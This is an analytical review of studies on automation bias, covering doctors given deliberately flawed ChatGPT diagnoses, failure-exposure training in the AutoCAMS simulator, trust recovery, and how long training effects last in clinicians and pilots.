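The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. Half of the doctors had the model's original recommendations, and the other half had versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

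| Measure | Unaltered advice (22 doctors) | Errors in three of six cases (22 doctors) | Adjusted difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of the wrong advice, because the second group received it in only half of their cases. If those doctors did as well on their three unaltered cases as the other group did, they got the first diagnosis wrong in about 38% of the altered ones, compared with less than 10% for doctors given the unaltered advice.

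Subtracting one accuracy from the other, as with the mammogram readers, gives a deference rate of about 0.29, or 0.37 using the adjusted difference. This assumes that the planted errors didn't make doctors distrust the good advice. If some doctors noticed a mistake and then ignored sound recommendations, part of the loss in accuracy came from relying too little on the advice, and the true deference rate was lower.

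About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A deference rate of 0.29 across all the doctors would therefore mean a rate of about 0.41 among those who consulted it. Gaube's doctors, who were not given an AI course for the experiment, had rates of 0.40 and 0.38. This similarity weakly suggests that the course did little to make doctors check the advice. However, the two experiments used different cases, and Gaube's doctors saw the advice whether they wanted it or not, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

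The published intervals may also be too narrow, because they are about as wide as they would be if each doctor's six answers were unrelated. If errors clustered by doctor as much as they did by student in Skitka's study, the intervals would be about 50% wider. Both would still exclude zero, so wrong advice clearly did harm.

### The missing untrained group

The researchers randomised the quality of the advice, and every doctor in both groups had taken the course. The results show that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but not how vulnerable they would have been without the training. They are equally consistent with the course preventing more than a third of errors, if untrained doctors would have erred in 60% of the altered cases, and with it preventing none, if untrained doctors would also have erred in 38%.

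Other trials from 2025 and 2026 have the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in which 60 doctors in Pakistan took AI training. The researchers then randomly gave half of them access to a language model, while the rest used conventional resources. Because all the doctors were trained, the trial measures how much the model helps trained doctors but can't show how much the training contributed to any benefit.

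*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests whether a behavioural nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented, helps doctors match their scrutiny to the accuracy of AI advice. The trial randomised 72 AI-trained doctors, who worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. Because all the doctors had already been trained, the trial can show whether their training left room for improvement, but not how much the training had helped.

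*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) is the abstract of a talk at KAUST, a Saudi university, about four studies of language models and doctors. It presents the benefits of AI training alongside doctors' remaining vulnerability to automation bias. A trial would have to randomise who took the training to establish that it reduced the bias, though listeners could easily conclude from the abstract that it had partly done so.

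Such a trial could still give everyone the training. Researchers could enrol doctors who want the course, randomly choose half to take it now, and test everyone on cases with planted errors before the other half begin. Recruiting enough doctors would be harder. If each doctor saw three of these cases and errors were moderately clustered by doctor, detecting a fall in the error rate from 40% to 30% would take about 180 doctors per group, around eight times the group size in the 2025 trial.

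### Courses that raise trust

Most evaluations of AI courses measure whether people do better work with AI afterwards, not whether they make fewer automation-bias errors. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, 326 doctors took a test of clinical competence before and after a 90-minute course, with AI allowed, and their scores improved. The researchers varied the order of the two tests, which made no significant difference to the scores. This suggests that the improvement did not come from one test being easier. But every doctor took the course, so some of the gain could have come from familiarity with the format or a second attempt at using the AI.

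After the course, the share of doctors who believed that well-used AI was more than 80% accurate in diagnosis and treatment planning nearly tripled. The doctors were also more willing to use it in practice and more confident using it. The researchers count this as a success, and it may be one, since doctors who distrust a good aid lose its benefits. But greater trust could also increase errors when the aid is wrong, and a test of overall competence would not reveal that.

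An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases alone, the AI is right in 90%, and a course raises the doctor's deference rate from 0.3 to 0.6:

| | Before the course (*d* = 0.3) | After the course (*d* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 76% | 82% |
| Errors when the AI is wrong | 51% | 72% |

The doctor's score goes up by 6 points and the course looks effective, but the doctor has become much less able to catch the AI's mistakes. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how serious the mistakes are and whether anyone else would catch them. An employer can tell which kind of improvement a course produced only if the evaluation includes cases with wrong advice and scores them separately. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, which is a further reason to make this check for short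 courses.

Medical schools have begun to build such cases into teaching. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot in a web application built for the exercise. The pilot has no baseline for the students' errors because the lecture came first. A pilot like this can show that an exercise is practical and that students still make automation-bias errors after a lecture, but measuring the lecture's effect would require some students to do the exercise before hearing it.

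### The awareness duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also addresses automation bias, which it describes as the possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education and medical devices. Providers must deliver these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

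These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The Act asks that people be able to stay aware, but it sets no target error rate. Skitka's experiment gives the most favourable estimate of what a briefing alone might do. Suppose an aid handles 10,000 cases a year and is wrong in 2% of them. At the rates in her experiment, staff with ordinary instructions would follow about 128 of the 200 wrong recommendations, and briefed staff about 86. Preventing those 42 errors costs almost nothing, so an organisation should want to do it, but it should design the rest of the process to allow for the other 86. The real figure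 could be higher or lower, since Skitka's students were tested within the hour and were operating a joystick at the same time.

The Act requires more than awareness for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs shared one aid and did no better than students flying alone. Two checkers would have a much better chance of catching a false match if each examined the photograph before seeing what the system or the other checker concluded.

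## Experiments in which the aid fails during training

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the best-known experiments on failure-exposure training, in which the aid fails during practice. They told all participants that the aid might fail, but only half of them experienced failures during practice. The experiments therefore measure how much experiencing failures helps beyond a warning alone.

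### The AutoCAMS task

The team used AutoCAMS, the simulated spacecraft life-support system from the later experiments with 56 and 88 students. Its five subsystems keep oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within a target range without the operator's help. The operator's main work starts when something breaks:

1. A valve leaks or jams, or a sensor goes wrong, and a reading begins to drift. The master alarm comes on, and the operator clicks an icon to confirm having noticed it.
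2. The aid shows a diagnosis and a list of recommended actions.
3. The operator can check the diagnosis against the tank levels, the gas flows and a graph of the last four minutes. Each of these stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and disappears again after ten seconds. For most faults, two to four readings are enough to settle whether the diagnosis is right.
4. The operator controls the faulty subsystem by hand, picks a repair order from a menu and sends it. The repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the order fits the fault.
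5. The operator checks that everything is back in range and switches off the alarm mode.

Meanwhile, the operator has to write down one reading every minute and click on a connection symbol as soon as it appears, about once a minute. Opening three readings to verify a diagnosis takes attention away from these side tasks, and the diagnosis is nearly always right.

The aid can miss a fault, so no alarm comes on and the operator will notice only by opening readings during a quiet period. It can also name the wrong fault, so the operator has to find the true cause alone. The researchers counted an omission error if the operator had not activated the alarm mode by the time a reading left the outer limits of its range. They counted a commission error if the operator sent the wrong repair order that the aid had suggested.

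They also measured checking by clicks per minute in the two minutes before a fault, when the aid was signalling that all was well, and by the share of necessary readings the operator opened between the alarm and the repair order.

### Practice with wrong diagnoses

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people practise with the aid. For one group it diagnosed all ten practice faults correctly, and for the other it got two of the ten wrong. In a later test, the group that had seen errors opened more of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. They concluded that training with errors reduced complacency but might not remove it.

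When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five of the 24 participants (21%, 95% interval 7% to 42%) followed it, according to Manzey and colleagues. In their abstract, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey say that exposure to the aid's failures during training improved checking, but they do not claim that it reduced commission errors.

An experiment this small could hardly have shown such a reduction. If each group had 12 people, the difference would have been significant only if all five errors came from the group without exposure (p = 0.04). A split of four to one would have given p = 0.32. The experiment did show that people who made commission errors had generally checked less. Since exposure improved checking, exposure probably reduces errors too, but this is an inference.

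The 88-student experiment comes closer to observing it, since students who had already met a false diagnosis were much less likely to follow another one. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), a conference paper on the same experiment, adds that among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the others 92.0%. But the failure came at the start of the working session, after training had ended, so the experiment shows that meeting a wrong diagnosis protects people for the next hour or two of the same kind of work, which is less than a training programme needs to achieve.

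### Practice with missed faults

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested the other kind of failure. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the fault-finding procedure. The students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour, then worked with it for 100 minutes.

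In the practice hour, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group. For the other, it missed two faults and diagnosed the remaining eight correctly. The experimenter also had these students record each fault and told them every 20 minutes how well they had done, to make sure they noticed the misses.

The test contained 14 faults. The aid detected and diagnosed the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the last. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

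| | Practice with a faultless aid | Practice with two missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per minute in quiet periods, faults 1–9 | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first test miss (fault 10) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Omission errors at the second test miss (fault 13) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Commission errors at the false diagnosis (fault 14) | about 74% | about 74% |

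At the first miss, students exposed to failures in training erred less than a quarter as often as the others (risk ratio 0.23, 95% interval 0.06 to 0.83). The gap was 62 percentage points (interval 19 to 81), so the true benefit could be very large or fairly modest, but it is unlikely to be zero. The aid had by then handled nine faults in a row correctly, which would have taken over an hour if the faults were evenly spaced. The exposed students had also kept up their monitoring during that period, although the difference in clicks between the groups only just reached statistical significance.

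At the second miss the gap had almost disappeared, because the students without exposure had improved from 80% errors to 22%. They had learned about as much from one real failure during work as the others had from two failures in practice. The training therefore helped mainly at the first failure. A trainee can learn from a first failure in a simulator without harm, but in a chemical plant the first missed alarm may cause an accident.

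The counts cover only 21 of the 23 students at the first miss and 20 at the second, and the team does not explain why the others are missing. Even if the two students left out at the first miss were both in the unexposed group and caught the fault, that group's error rate would have been 67% instead of 80%, and the benefit would still be large.

### Protection against the practised failure only

Practice with missed faults did not improve how the students handled wrong diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, and 17 of the 23 students (74%) followed the false diagnosis at the end, with nearly equal numbers from each group. Those who caught it had opened 89% of the necessary readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

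Wrong diagnoses in practice had the opposite pattern of effects. According to Bahner and colleagues, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reported in 2006 that students who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but opened no more readings than other students while the aid was silent. Each group learned to distrust the function that had failed but kept trusting the other, even though both belong to the same aid and appear on the same screen.

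Research on simple warning systems distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when the alarm is silent. Misses should undermine reliance and false alarms should undermine compliance, although researchers disagree about how separate the two are. Bahner and her colleagues extended the distinction from plain alarms to an aid that also gives diagnoses.

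The students' behaviour also makes sense as learning from evidence. The chance of a failure can be estimated simply by adding one to the number of failures seen and dividing by the number of cases plus two. Just before the false diagnosis, the exposed students had seen 19 diagnoses and the others 21, all correct. By that rule, the chance that the next one would be wrong was 4.8% for the exposed students and 4.3% for the others, so neither group had reason to be warier than the other. But before the first test miss, the exposed students had seen two misses in 19 faults, so their estimated chance of another miss was 14%, against 5% for students who had seen none.

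The rule explains the second miss less well. By then it gives the unexposed students an estimate of only 8%, half that of the exposed students, yet the two groups made errors at almost the same rate. People seem to react to a failure much more strongly than its share of their experience justifies, as the trust ratings in the 88-student experiment also suggested.

The evidence for specificity is better for checking than for errors. The false diagnosis was the last event of the test, so every student had already seen the aid miss two faults, including those who had practised with a faultless aid. The comparison is therefore between students who had seen four misses and students who had seen two, and it can't show what someone who had seen none would have done. The groups were also very small. If 8 of 11 exposed students and 9 of 12 others followed the false diagnosis, the 95% interval for the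 difference would extend about 36 percentage points in each direction, so a sizeable effect in either direction would still be possible. The checking scores are a cleaner comparison because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid failed in the test.

The 74% rate is puzzling because only 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. Half of those participants had practised with wrong diagnoses, but that cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all five who erred were in the other half, the error rate in that half would be only 42%. Including the later experiments with 56 and 88 students, rates for students who had never met a false diagnosis have ranged from 20% to 74% in a single laboratory, so only comparisons between groups in the same experiment are worth much.

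### Three training groups and a week's gap

Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) tested both kinds of failure in one experiment. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task. One group practised with an aid that never failed, another with an aid that detected faults but sometimes misdiagnosed them, and a third with an aid that sometimes missed them. A week later, everyone worked with the aid for three hours and encountered both a misdiagnosis and a miss.

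Automation bias was very high when people who had practised with misses met a misdiagnosis. This fits the Berlin finding that practice with misses does not protect against wrong diagnoses. Such practice may even make matters worse, because trainees learn that the aid misses problems and may conclude that whatever it does report is correct. If so, this would help explain why 74% of Bahner's students followed the false diagnosis after a session in which the aid's only failures had been misses. The explanation could apply to both groups, since the students without exposure had also met those misses.

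Bahner and her colleagues in Berlin called experience of failures in training "an effective countermeasure to reduce automation misuse", but two other results fit poorly with this advice. In their abstract, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell say only that such experience "has some consequences", and do not claim that either group with a faulty aid made fewer errors in general. They also found that the three kinds of training produced differences in trust, but that these disappeared during the test. This may be because everyone experienced failures in the test itself, which would have brought the groups' opinions of the aid together, much as the first miss evened out the error rates in Berlin.

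The three groups averaged 15 people each. With groups that small, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 50 percentage points or more between two groups, so this one could easily have missed a moderate benefit of practising with misdiagnoses.

Automation-bias errors were also much more frequent when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. In the Berlin test too, 74% of the students followed the false diagnosis, while 20% made an omission error when the aid missed a fault just before it. Training with misses does little to prevent errors on wrong diagnoses, so a trainer with time for only one kind of failure would do better to choose wrong diagnoses, at least for an aid of this type. The choice would be different for an aid that mainly raises alarms.

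Bahner and her colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function of the aid. That is manageable for an aid that only detects and diagnoses faults. But an aid with five functions, each of which could give no output or the wrong output, has ten kinds of failure. Showing trainees two examples of each, at the Berlin rate of two failures in ten cases, would take 100 cases. At the Berlin pace of ten cases an hour, each person would need ten hours of practice.

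### The cost in rejected correct advice

A trainee who becomes suspicious of an aid may reject good advice along with bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. A person relies on an aid appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Bahner's team reported the students' clicks, omission errors and commission errors, but not how often they rejected correct diagnoses or how well they did the side tasks. Few students would have rejected a correct diagnosis after checking it properly, because the readings show whether it is right. The more likely drawback was extra effort. The exposed students made 4.6 more clicks per minute in quiet periods, which would add about 460 clicks over 100 minutes if they kept up that rate.

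Where the evidence is less decisive, suspicion of the aid reduces accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested ways of presenting AI advice and included no training, but it measured both how often people rejected wrong advice and how often they accepted correct advice. The AI was right in 75% of the trials. The table compares two versions of the interface. Overall accuracy is calculated on the assumption that a person who overrides wrong advice gets the right answer.

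| | First version | Fourth version |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 62% | 67% |

Users of the first version caught more of the AI's mistakes, so that version would have looked better in a test that used only wrong advice. But they also rejected more good advice, and since good advice was three times as common, they ended up less accurate. Both groups were less accurate than the AI alone. Across the experiment, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

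Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes, makes the point exact. Take the share of wrong advice that people override (*H*) and the share of right advice that they override (*F*), and convert each into a position on the standard bell curve with the function *z*. The ability to discriminate is then:

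*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

A *d′* of zero means that a person overrides right and wrong advice equally often. It is about 0.31 for the first version (*H* = 0.438, *F* = 0.322) and about 0.38 for the fourth. Both are close to zero, and the versions differ almost entirely in how willing people were to override. The researchers reach the same conclusion from their own analysis.

Failure-exposure training could work in either way. If it teaches people which readings to open and what a wrong diagnosis looks like, *d′* should rise. If it only lowers their opinion of the aid, *H* and *F* will rise together. Suppose that, after training, people reject an additional share *x* of wrong advice and an additional share *y* of right advice. On a task with two possible answers, an aid that is right in a share *r* of cases then gives a change in accuracy of:

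(1 − *r*)*x* − *ry*

The training improves accuracy only if *x*/*y* is greater than *r*/(1 − *r*), where *x* and *y* are the percentage-point increases in how often people reject wrong and right advice, and *r* is the share of the aid's advice that is right. If the aid is right 75% of the time, rejection of wrong advice has to rise by more than three points for every point that rejection of right advice rises. If the aid is right 95% of the time, it has to rise by more than 19. This is hard to achieve with training that makes people more suspicious in general, and it gets harder as aids improve.

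The calculation treats the two mistakes as equally serious. If following wrong advice does 20 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the left-hand side is multiplied by 20, and even crude suspicion of a 95% accurate aid can do more good than harm. A missed aneurysm may be fatal, while a false alarm leads to an extra scan, so hospitals may reasonably accept that staff will reject a good deal of right advice. But they would need to know *y* to decide, and the AutoCAMS reports do not include it.

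Showing people an AI's track record is easier than making it fail in front of them, but it may make them rely on it more. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong after seeing a display of its past performance. The researchers suspect that the display increased reliance because it added complexity without explaining the model. A good aid's record also consists mostly of successes, while the Berlin trainees saw two failures in ten and had to deal with them. Questions that prompted people to examine the AI's reasoning worked better in the same experiment. With these questions, people followed correct suggestions more often and wrong ones less often, which is the pattern that a rise in *d′* would produce.

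Seeing an aid fail can also make people trust it too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make errors, even though its performance was still within the expected range. Hospital staff whose training began with a run of dramatic mistakes by the AI could end up ignoring a useful program.

### From students to professionals

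Medical writers have begun to recommend this kind of training before it has been well tested. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI is set up to give wrong recommendations, along with an independent first assessment by the clinician and a pause whenever the AI's output conflicts with bedside findings. These proposals are sensible, but trials that randomly assign working doctors, pilots or controllers to such training and count both kinds of mistake are hard to find, and the evidence still comes mainly from a few dozen engineering students in Berlin.

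Those students had no previous experience of AutoCAMS, and they all learned it in the same few hours. A professional who has used an aid for ten years has formed habits and seen it work thousands of times, so two staged failures in an afternoon may have little effect. But by the deference formula, the same improvement in checking should prevent more errors among skilled people. Which of these matters more is an open question, and experiments on students cannot answer it.

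Evidence that an aid is wrong also looks different in a real job than in AutoCAMS, where operators can click on readings to check. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) that gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Accurate information from the aid improved the pilots' decisions. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than with no aid, and followed it even though the aircraft's movement, which they could feel in the controls, contradicted it. Knowing that the aid can fail would help these pilots only if they also knew which sensations went with which kind of ice, and a trainer would have to teach that separately.

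Inaccurate advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. This is a reason for people to practise with the exact version of the aid they will use, though the evidence is mixed. In an AutoCAMS experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), people whose aid carried out the whole repair unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses than people who had to act on the recommendations themselves. The time limits differed between the versions, so the result is hard to interpret.

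The aid also failed far more often during practice than many workplace aids do. It failed two times in ten during practice (20%) and on three of 14 faults in the test (21%), so Bahner's exposed students were tested at almost exactly the failure rate they had practised with, which is the most favourable condition for the training. With many workplace aids, a person who stayed as watchful as those students would be checking hundreds of correct outputs for each wrong one.

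Trainers can hardly avoid exaggerating how often the aid fails. If an aid failed on 1% of faults and practice matched that rate, only about one trainee in ten would meet a failure in ten practice faults. It would take about 230 faults to give each trainee a 90% chance of meeting one. Trainers who use a 20% rate instead must either tell trainees that it is inflated, which may weaken the lesson, or let them believe it, which may make them reject too much good advice. The Berlin experiments used only one rate, so they cannot show how much the choice of rate matters.

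Bahner's students also took the test on the same day as their practice with the aid, in the same simulation, and the missed faults in the test were the same kind of failure they had practised with. Their caution did not carry over from one function of an aid to another on the same screen, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a different aid. Practice with many kinds of failure might produce a more general habit of checking, but these experiments used one kind at a time.

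A more convincing trial would have professionals use the aid they already use at work, randomly assign half of them to practice with failures, and then test everyone on a first failure during work that looks ordinary. It would need about 82 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in commission errors from 40% to 20%. With 12 people in each group, which the first Berlin experiment had if its groups were equal, the chance is less than one in five. The trial would also need to include enough correct advice to measure how often each group rejected it.

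## Evidence on how long training effects last

Staff may take a course once and then work with an aid for years, so the value of failure-exposure training depends on how long the extra checking lasts. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the same day as the practice. Manzey and colleagues provided more evidence on duration in their 88-student AutoCAMS experiment, because they varied how long the students worked with a reliable aid between failures.

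### Half an hour and two hours after a failure

According to Reichenbach and colleagues, the students spent about four hours on the first of three days learning to find and repair seven kinds of fault by hand. On the second day they had to pass a 45-minute test to stay in the experiment. On the third day they first used the aid, in a short practice run in which all its diagnoses were correct. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect and that they should always cross-check it.

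The team randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the working session. It then gave either five correct diagnoses in one 30-minute block or 20 in four blocks, and then another false one. The other two groups had the same sequences without the early failure. The team told everyone to expect five blocks so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

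The table shows how many students followed the final false diagnosis. The intervals are calculated from the published counts.

| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | No earlier failure | Earlier false diagnosis | Gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (about 30 minutes) | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) | 27 points (7 to 48) |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 5 points (−16 to +25) |

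The early failure helped students who met the next failure half an hour later. After two hours, the groups with and without it differed by a single student. The benefit shrank by 23 points, with an interval from about −6 to +52, so the protection may have faded within two hours, but chance could also explain the pattern. Manzey and colleagues report that the number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference to errors. They tested errors overall, so their result doesn't show whether the early failure protected students less after 20 correct diagnoses than after five.

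Adding the two rows together gives the contrast the paper emphasises, with 2 errors among 44 students who had the early failure and 9 among 44 who did not. The reported chi-square statistic is 5.10 (p ≈ 0.02). When counts are this small, statisticians often apply a continuity correction, because the number of errors can change only in whole steps. This lowers the statistic to about 3.7 (p = 0.053). Fisher's exact test, which avoids the chi-square approximation, gives p = 0.049. The early failure probably reduced errors, but the evidence is borderline at the usual 0.05 threshold, and a difference of seven students is a weak basis for a training policy.

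### Trust came back while checking stayed high

The two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses also rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. Students who saw no early failure trusted the aid more as the session went on, but after the false diagnosis at the end, their trust dropped slightly below its starting level. Students who saw the early failure lost trust sharply, had not regained it after five correct diagnoses, and recovered slowly over the next ten. The second failure lowered their trust again, but by less than the first.

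Manzey and colleagues estimated that trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. The figure is rough because the last rating before the second failure came after about 15. Even then, the students who had seen the early failure trusted the aid less than the others did.

Their checking followed a different pattern. They opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among the students who had seen no failure, a gap with a 95% interval of about 1 to 10 points. If each diagnosis needed three readings, the students who had seen the early failure would skip one or two of the 60 readings needed for 20 diagnoses, and the others would skip about five. The gap did not change significantly over the four blocks, and the more thorough students did not take significantly longer to check.

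Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure of the aid has a more lasting effect on what people do than on how much they say they trust the aid. An employer who surveyed staff about trust a few weeks after a course could therefore decide that the lesson had worn off when people were still checking as they should. But the students in the laboratory had little reason to check less carefully. The experimenters had told them to cross-check everything, and their only competing work was two simple side tasks. Checking stayed above 90% in both groups. A nurse or a pilot with a queue of more urgent work has more reason to let the habit go.

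For training to keep preventing errors, people must also keep taking in and using the readings they check. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, six had checked incompletely, four had looked at the readings without taking them in, and one had discounted them but could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who caught the false diagnosis, all but four recalled everything they had checked.

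The recall test came after the decision, so some of the four may have read the values correctly and then misremembered them to fit the diagnosis they had accepted. Either way, their click logs showed complete checks. If a hospital or control room monitored staff for months after a course by logging which screens they opened, it would catch incomplete checks but miss errors like these, which made up over a third of the total.

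### One week, and nothing after that

In the only experiment on failure exposure that appears to have left a longer gap before testing, 45 people returned a week after training. Those who had practised with misses followed wrong diagnoses very often, so training may have some effect for at least a week, though this one was unwelcome. Nobody tested the same groups on the day they trained, so the experiment cannot show whether any helpful effect had faded during the week or had never been large.

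No one appears to have published a follow-up of a month or more after failure-exposure training. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the value of a course depends heavily on how fast its effect decays. Suppose training cuts errors on wrong advice from 20% to 5%, and staff repeat it once a year. If half the benefit disappears every six months, the training prevents an average of about 8 errors per 100 pieces of wrong advice over the year. If half disappears every month, it prevents fewer than 2. The results of the two-hour session in Berlin are compatible with either rate.

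A follow-up study needs different people for each delay, because each test failure teaches participants something. Bahner's students who had practised with a faultless aid learned from a single miss. Detecting a difference between 20% and 5% with 80% power takes about 75 people per group, so comparing trained and untrained people after a day, a month and six months would take about 450. At the €70 that Manzey and colleagues paid each student, the fees would total about €31,500. That is not a large sum for a question that affects every such course, but finding 450 professionals would be much harder.

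How fast the effect of training fades at work probably also depends on how often the aid is wrong. A person who handles 20 cases a day with an aid that is wrong in 2% of them gets wrong advice every two or three working days, and noticing even some of it would serve as a refresher. With an aid that is wrong once in 10,000 cases, the same person gets wrong advice about once in 500 working days. Training matters most with the second kind of aid, because the first failure may be the only one, but its effect also has more time to fade before that failure happens.

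### Job skills after months without practice

The remaining evidence is indirect because it covers how well people retain job skills, not whether they check a fallible aid.

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, trained 25 people on the spacecraft simulation that later developed into AutoCAMS. Some learned exact procedures for each disturbance, and others learned how the parts of the system affect one another. They took a one-hour test, and 17 of them returned eight months later without having practiced in between. There was no general decline in performance, although the team had expected one. On complex faults, however, the participants concentrated more on the main control task than before.

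This is encouraging about skill, though eight people did not return, and they may have been the ones who would have done worst. It is less encouraging about whether people keep checking the aid. Sauer and colleagues work from a theory that people under strain protect their main task by putting less effort into everything else, so their results look normal even though they are working differently. Someone returning to a job after a long break might do the same, and might be tempted to stop checking an aid that is nearly always right. A retention test in which the aid worked perfectly would not reveal this change.

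They also cite earlier work finding that people forget very little of a skill that needs continuous control, such as steering, but more easily forget procedures made up of separate steps. Verifying a diagnosis in AutoCAMS is this kind of procedure, since the operator has to remember which readings to open and how they should relate to each other.

The deference formula shows why a test of job skill cannot replace a test of whether people still check advice. The invented expert is right 90% of the time alone, and training lowered the expert's deference rate from 0.4 to 0.2, which cut the error rate under wrong advice from 46% to 28%. If the expert's accuracy alone later fell to 80% but the deference rate stayed at 0.2, the error rate would rise to 36%. If accuracy stayed at 90% but the deference rate returned to 0.4, the error rate would return to 46%, and an annual test of unaided skill would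 not detect the change.

### What airline pilots retain

Airline pilots spend most of each flight supervising automation but must still be able to take over. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control had held up reasonably well, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

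The skills a pilot needs to notice that an aid is wrong held up least well. But Casner and his colleagues had not tested the same pilots years earlier, so they could not measure how much anyone had lost. They conclude only that retention of the cognitive skills "may depend" on how actively pilots supervise the automation. With 16 people, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.8. Pilots who daydream may also have been weaker at these tasks all along.

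In a related experiment on emergency training, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, presented 18 airline pilots with events that they regularly practise, such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when an event came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied a great deal when the same event came unexpectedly.

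This experiment tested surprise, not the passage of time, but it affects how to interpret any follow-up. Trainees who meet the aid's failures only in a simulator, at the point in the session where failures usually come, may learn to expect them there. If so, they could pass a refresher test every year and still miss a failure during ordinary work. A follow-up would have to hide the failure in work that looks routine, as in the Berlin students' last block.

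The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, requires airlines to check each pilot's proficiency twice a year, and European guidance asks them to cover all major system failures in simulator training over a three-year cycle. A pilot may therefore practice a particular failure only once in three years, a far longer interval than the two hours in Berlin.

Regulators chose these intervals for many skills at once and must have considered logistics as well as forgetting, so the intervals are not evidence that training lasts six months or three years. Because nearly all airline pilots follow the cycle, researchers also cannot observe what happens to pilots who don't.

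### Whether expertise itself erodes

Long use of an automated aid might also weaken the expertise that makes checking its output worthwhile. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI tool for spotting these growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

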